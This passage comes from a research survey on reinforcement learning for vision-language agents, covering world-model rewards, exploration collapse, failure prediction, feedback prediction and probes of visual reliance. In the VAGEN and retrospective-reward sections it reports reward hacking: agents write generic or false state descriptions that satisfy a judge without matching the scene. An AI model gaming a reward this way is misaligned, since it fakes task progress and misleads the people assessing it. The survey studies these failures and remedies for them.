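| Reinforcement learning, free reasoning | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning, required descriptions and predictions | 0.76 |
| The same, with the accuracy reward and turn-by-turn credit | 0.82 |

Most of the improvement came from reinforcement learning with ordinary written reasoning. Requiring descriptions and predictions added 0.09, and rewarding their accuracy added at most 0.06, since the last row also includes the change in credit assignment. The final gain was largest in Sokoban, where the score rose from 0.61 to 0.79, and was 0.06 or less in the other tasks.

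Describing the current state and predicting the next one helped with different tasks. A model that only described the current state scored 0.74 at finding objects but zero with the robot arm. One that only predicted the next state scored 0.62 at finding objects and 0.82 with the robot arm. The robot-arm results are weaker evidence about vision because the prompt lists object positions as numbers. The agent may still need the image to tell which object is at which position.

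The accuracy reward also led some agents to learn a new shortcut, writing generic descriptions that satisfied the judge with little reference to the particular scene. Wang and colleagues found this especially in agents trained with turn-by-turn credit, a method that made them better at maximising the reward in general. The incentive is strong because an agent with perfect descriptions and predictions would earn 10 points over ten turns before discounting, as much as the researchers' example reward for completing the task. The researchers also developed methods to reduce the problem.

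An agent may not act on what it describes, even when the description is accurate. The ALFWorld agent that walked away after writing that it had found the statue would still have received a full score for its description.

### Inferring the action from its result

In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) supplement the prediction of an action's result with a check that works backward from the result to the action, which they call retrospective world modelling. After each action, the agent describes the new state. The same model then receives only the descriptions from before and after the action, without the action history, and scores every possible action by how well it would explain the change.

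If vₐ is the score of the action the agent took and v* is the highest score among the others, the extra reward is

(vₐ − v*) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

Suppose scores run from 0 to 10 and an agent in Sokoban moves right. If "right" scores 9 and the next best action scores 4, the reward is 0.5. If a wall blocked the move, the two descriptions should be identical, so "right" explains the result no better than any other blocked move, and the reward is zero or negative. Training adds this reward to the turn in which the agent acted, so the agent gets a signal about each action without waiting for the end of the task.

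This could teach an agent to notice silent failures, but the check compares the action with the agent's own descriptions. An agent that assumes its push worked may write that the box has moved right when the image shows it in its old position. The action "right" fully explains the described change, so the agent earns a high reward for a false description. The method therefore also needs a way to tie the descriptions to the image, and its full version uses a VAGEN-style judge for this.

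The method raised average success from 8% to 81% over four tasks: Sokoban, FrozenLake, navigation and robot manipulation. This increase doesn't measure the effect of the retrospective reward alone, because the full version of the method also uses VAGEN's judge and credit assignment. To make the reward harder to exploit, Liu and colleagues tested several forms of it and several limits on what the model sees when scoring actions.

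### Learning how the environment works before pursuing rewards

Reinforcement learning can also fail because the agent stops trying different things, which *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* calls exploration collapse. In Sokoban, ordinary reinforcement learning raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's chance of succeeding in one attempt (Pass@1) from 16.3% to 25.6%, but lowered its chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts (Pass@8) from 47.3% to 34.0%.

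If eight attempts at a puzzle were independent and each had a 25.6% chance of success, at least one would succeed 91% of the time. The actual figure is 34.0%, so the trained agent mostly either solves a puzzle on every attempt or fails on every attempt. More attempts at the puzzles it fails therefore add little, and reinforcement learning has few successes on those puzzles to learn from.

The researchers attribute the collapse to unfamiliar descriptions of the state. Their agents read Sokoban boards as grids of text symbols, and the researchers used perplexity to measure how poorly the model predicted this text. Guessing evenly among the seven possible symbols for a square would give a perplexity of 7, but the model's perplexity on the boards was 163.9. Adding a sentence with the coordinates of the player, box and target lowered it to 19.6. The researchers saw no collapse in ALFWorld or WebShop,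 where the model's perplexity on the text was much lower.

Their remedy, SPA, teaches the model about the environment before any reinforcement learning:

1. Add the coordinates to each board.
2. Let the untrained model play, writing a description of the board, a plan and a prediction before each action.
3. Replace its descriptions and predictions with the true states from the simulator, but keep its plans and actions.
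4. Fine-tune the model on these corrected records.
5. Train it with reinforcement learning on the task reward alone.

The table gives the results for the same model as percentages.

| Training | Sokoban, one attempt | Sokoban, eight attempts | FrozenLake, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 25.6 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
| With coordinates | 52.7 | 53.9 | 27.6 |
| SPA | 59.8 | 69.5 | 70.9 |

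SPA raised Sokoban success from 25.6% to 59.8%, but 27 of those 34 points came from giving the agent coordinates. For an agent with a camera, the equivalent would be writing object positions into the prompt, which would leave it with less need to use the image. SPA's later steps, which are more relevant to vision, added 7 points in Sokoban and 43 in FrozenLake, and Pass@8 in Sokoban rose by nearly 16 points.

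The fine-tuning needed accurate states to work. When the records kept the model's own descriptions and predictions instead, Sokoban success was only 39.2%, worse than with no fine-tuning. Training on records of random actions gave 20.2%. A household robot would therefore need a reliable source of true states during training, such as a simulator, and would have to apply what it learned outside training. SPA's results on transfer are discouraging, since an agent trained on Sokoban scored 15.9% in FrozenLake, slightly below the untrained model's 17.2%.

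The researchers also adapted VAGEN's accuracy reward to their text grids, and the agent trained with it reached 44.5% in Sokoban. They suggest that rewarding predictions during reinforcement learning interferes with the task reward, so it works better to teach prediction beforehand. However, they may not have found the best settings for VAGEN, and they ran each version only once. VAGEN was also designed for images, where describing the state is a much larger part of the problem.

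### Learning which actions will fail

An agent that learns only from expert demonstrations rarely sees a failed action. *Environmental Understanding Vision-Language Model for Embodied Agent* adds failures by having a model take random actions in ALFRED rooms and recording which ones fail. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter VLM on four groups of skills: recognising objects, planning, understanding actions, and recognising when a goal is complete. To learn about actions, the model predicts from one image whether an action will succeed, describes the change it would cause, and identifies which action occurred between two images.

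The agent's accuracy at predicting whether an action would succeed rose from 68.8% to 96.8%. A baseline trained mainly to copy expert actions scored 63.3%, so imitation alone hadn't taught it which actions would work. The skills also raised performance on 429 household tasks from 74.6% for the baseline to 83.5%. Leaving out the action-understanding skills lowered performance by 9.3 points, more than leaving out any other skill tested. The agent never uses these predictions during a task, so the benefit must come from what the model learned while training on them.

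When an action fails, the agent recovers by sampling ten candidate actions and trying the one the model rates most probable. If all ten repeat the failed action, the agent looks for the object again and retries the action with a new outline around the object. The table compares this method with recovery guided by messages from the environment. The second column shows results after an added round of reinforcement learning on cases where the model's answers had been inconsistent.

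| Recovery method | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.45% | 85.78% |
| Messages from the environment | 85.78% | 85.78% |
| Sampling alternatives | 85.78% | 86.48% |

Sampling and outside feedback tied after fine-tuning, and sampling led by three tasks after reinforcement learning. That lead is too small to show that sampling is better, but the results suggest that the agent could manage without outside feedback.

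The agent still needs to know when an action has failed, so the system treats an action as failed if the image hasn't changed. This suits AI2-THOR, where a failed action leaves the room unchanged. It would be unreliable in a real kitchen, where the image changes whenever a person walks past. Even in the simulator, successfully turning on a microwave could count as a failure if the microwave looks nearly the same on and off. The test also covers only part of a household task, because it gave the agent its subgoals and used expert movements to bring it to each object.

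### Learning from the feedback itself

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses the environment's responses as inputs, but never trains the model to predict them. Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TAPO*, add this as a second objective. After every few rounds of reinforcement learning, the model practises predicting the next observation from the current one and the action:

L = −log p(oₜ₊₁ | oₜ, aₜ)

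The data come from the attempts the agent has just made, so the method needs no expert and no extra interaction. Failed attempts are as useful as successful ones, because the environment's response is correct either way. For example, to predict when ALFWorld will return "Nothing happens", the model has to learn which actions don't work.

| Model and method | ALFWorld, without and with TAPO | WebShop, without and with TAPO |
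|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GRPO | 72.8 / 76.4 | 56.8 / 66.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, GiGPO | 86.7 / 88.4 | 67.4 / 71.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GRPO | 77.6 / 83.6 | 66.1 / 73.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GiGPO | 90.8 / 93.6 | 75.2 / 77.9 |

Success rose in all eight comparisons, although several of the gains are no larger than the reported variation of two to five points. The prediction practice kept helping throughout training. In WebShop, the small GRPO model reached 59.1% when the practice stopped after 20 steps, 61.8% when it stopped after 40, and 66.2% when it continued to the end. The practice also slightly lowered accuracy on school mathematics problems, from 57.9% to 56.5%.

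These agents read text and receive an action list, so TAPO's results don't concern vision directly. They also don't show whether the agents rely more on feedback. Li and colleagues found that the trained model predicts observations in WebShop much better, but a model can predict a failure message without using it to choose its next action. Chen and Chen's GiGPO-7B would make a good test case because it barely reacted to false reports of failure. If training it with TAPO raised its responsiveness well above 0.03, the training would have changed how it uses feedback.

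For an agent with a camera, the equivalent would be to predict the next image or a description of it. If the prediction target also includes a success message, the model can lower its loss by predicting the message and may learn little about the image.

### Whether reinforcement learning improves vision

VAGEN's scores show that reinforcement learning can make a visual agent much more successful, but they don't measure whether the agent sees better. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does, using Qwen2.5-VL-3B in four environments: FrozenLake, Sokoban, object search in AI2-THOR, and a card game in which the agent builds a sum equal to 12. Training raised task success from 15.6% to 78.1% in FrozenLake and from 13.5% to 80.4% in Sokoban.

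The researchers regularly tested the model during training with simple questions about single images, such as how many holes a FrozenLake map has. Accuracy rose in all four environments, by up to 11 percentage points. A copy trained on 2,400 expert demonstrations per environment didn't improve on these questions. This fits the earlier argument that reinforcement learning encourages a model to use the image when mistakes, such as walking into a hole, can't be undone.

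To find where the improvement came from, they trained probes to read the answers from the vision encoder and from two layers of the language model. The table shows the range of probe accuracy over all of training for the encoder, and the starting and highest reported accuracy for the language model layers.

| Part of the model | FrozenLake | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder | 65.6–68.9% | 20.7–23.6% |
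| Middle language layer | 80.6% → 93.3% | 47.9% → 63.6% |
| Last language layer | 80.6% → 85.6% | 46.4% → 60.7% |

The encoder's figures stayed level while the language layers' figures rose, mostly early in training. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly improved how the language part uses visual information.

The flat encoder results are weaker evidence than they look. Even before training, the probes read the number of holes more accurately from the language layers than from the encoder. Since the language layers get all their information about the picture from the encoder, its output must contain more information about the holes than its probe could find. A low probe score can mean that the information is in a form the probe can't easily read. The researchers also note that the encoder may have changed in ways the probes didn't detect.

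The untrained model answered only 28.9% of the FrozenLake questions correctly, although a probe could read the answer from its middle layer 80.6% of the time. Training raised accuracy by not much more than 11 points in any environment, so the trained model must still have answered fewer than half of these questions correctly, even though the probe's accuracy passed 90%. Reinforcement learning seems to have reduced the model's failure to use details it had encoded, but most of the problem remained.

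The researchers also measured attention. On average, an image token received 0.340 times as much attention as a typical token before training and 0.358 times as much afterwards. The figure for text tokens fell from 2.70 to 2.66. To test whether such a shift could improve the answers, they took the untrained model and added a constant to the attention scores of image tokens in the later half of its layers:

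softmax(QKᵀ/√d + λM)V

The first term inside the brackets is the usual attention score. M is 1 for image tokens and 0 for text tokens, so a positive λ gives the image more weight without changing anything the model has learned.

| Environment | No change | More attention to the image | More attention to text |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 28.9% | 33.9% | 23.3% |
| Card game | 82.2% | 83.3% | 77.8% |
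| Sokoban | 25.0% | 27.9% | 24.3% |
| Object search | 78.8% | 80.5% | 78.8% |

Increasing attention to the image helped in every environment, while increasing attention to text helped in none. The effects are small. Judging by the percentages, the FrozenLake test probably had 180 images, so the gain would be nine questions. Still, this is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed only the attention. They tested only questions about still images, not whether the same change would help an agent complete a task, which also requires planning.

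### Why attention doesn't measure reliance

Such experiments are needed because an agent's attention can be a misleading measure of its reliance on vision. The robot policy in *WALA* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is an example. It combines a VLM with a small network, the action head, that turns the VLM's output into movements. The VLM reads the camera images, the instruction and the robot's state, and condenses the relevant information into a set of latent action tokens. Normally the action head receives only these tokens.

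In one experiment, the researchers let the action head read all of the VLM's final output and measured where its attention went.

| Type of token | Share of attention |
|---|---|
| Latent action tokens | 64.52% |
| Robot state | 28.10% |
| Instruction | 7.26% |
| Image | 0.12% |

The shares in the table probably understate the total attention this robot gives to its camera image, because they compare the average token of each type and there are usually far more image tokens than others. With 32 latent action tokens and 1,000 image tokens, for example, the image tokens would together receive about 6% as much attention as the latent action tokens, even though the average image token receives only 0.2% as much as the average latent action token.

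The larger problem is that the latent action tokens can carry information from the image, because the VLM processes the pictures before it produces them. Liu and colleagues give some evidence that the tokens carry details of the particular scene. They trained a decoder to use the current view and these tokens to predict how the scene would change. When they replaced the tokens with ones from another episode of the same task, the prediction loss nearly tripled. Since the task was the same, the missing details must have come from something specific to the episode, such as the image or the robot's state.

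In the standard version of WALA, the action head can't attend to image tokens, yet the policy succeeds on 75.2% of a set of simulated tabletop tasks. A policy could therefore depend completely on the camera even if its last stage gives no attention to image tokens. To measure that dependence, a researcher would have to change the image before it enters the VLM and see whether the movements change.

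### Judging a remedy

Every method in this section might raise success without making the agent use its camera more, for example by improving its planning, search order or memory. A developer therefore also needs to measure how much the agent's choice changes when the deciding detail in the image changes.

The responsiveness score from LOOKOUT can measure whether an agent uses the image if the researcher edits images instead of text. In the coffee task, the simulator can render the same moment with a clean mug and with a dirty one, while the instruction, feedback and history stay the same. The score is the increase in the probability that the agent washes the mug when the dirty mug replaces the clean one. Irrelevant edits, such as a different wall colour, again serve as a control. The numbers below are invented.

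| Agent | Success | Change after relevant edits | Change after irrelevant edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the remedy | 70% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Remedy A | 82% | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| Remedy B | 76% | 0.48 | 0.06 |
| Remedy C | 71% | 0.45 | 0.40 |

Remedy A produced the most successful agent, but that agent uses the image little more than before and would probably fail in an office full of dirty mugs. Remedy B taught the agent to respond to the dirt. The agent with remedy C reacts to almost any change in the image, which may make it less reliable in a new kitchen.

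Several of these methods add data or training steps, so the comparison needs a control agent that gets the same amount of extra training without the remedy. The test images should also show rooms and objects absent from training, because otherwise the agent may just have learned to recognise one particular stain.

Another useful test is whether the agent still relies on accurate feedback when the image is ambiguous, as with AI2-THOR's microwaves. A remedy for ignoring the image could make the agent ignore this feedback instead.
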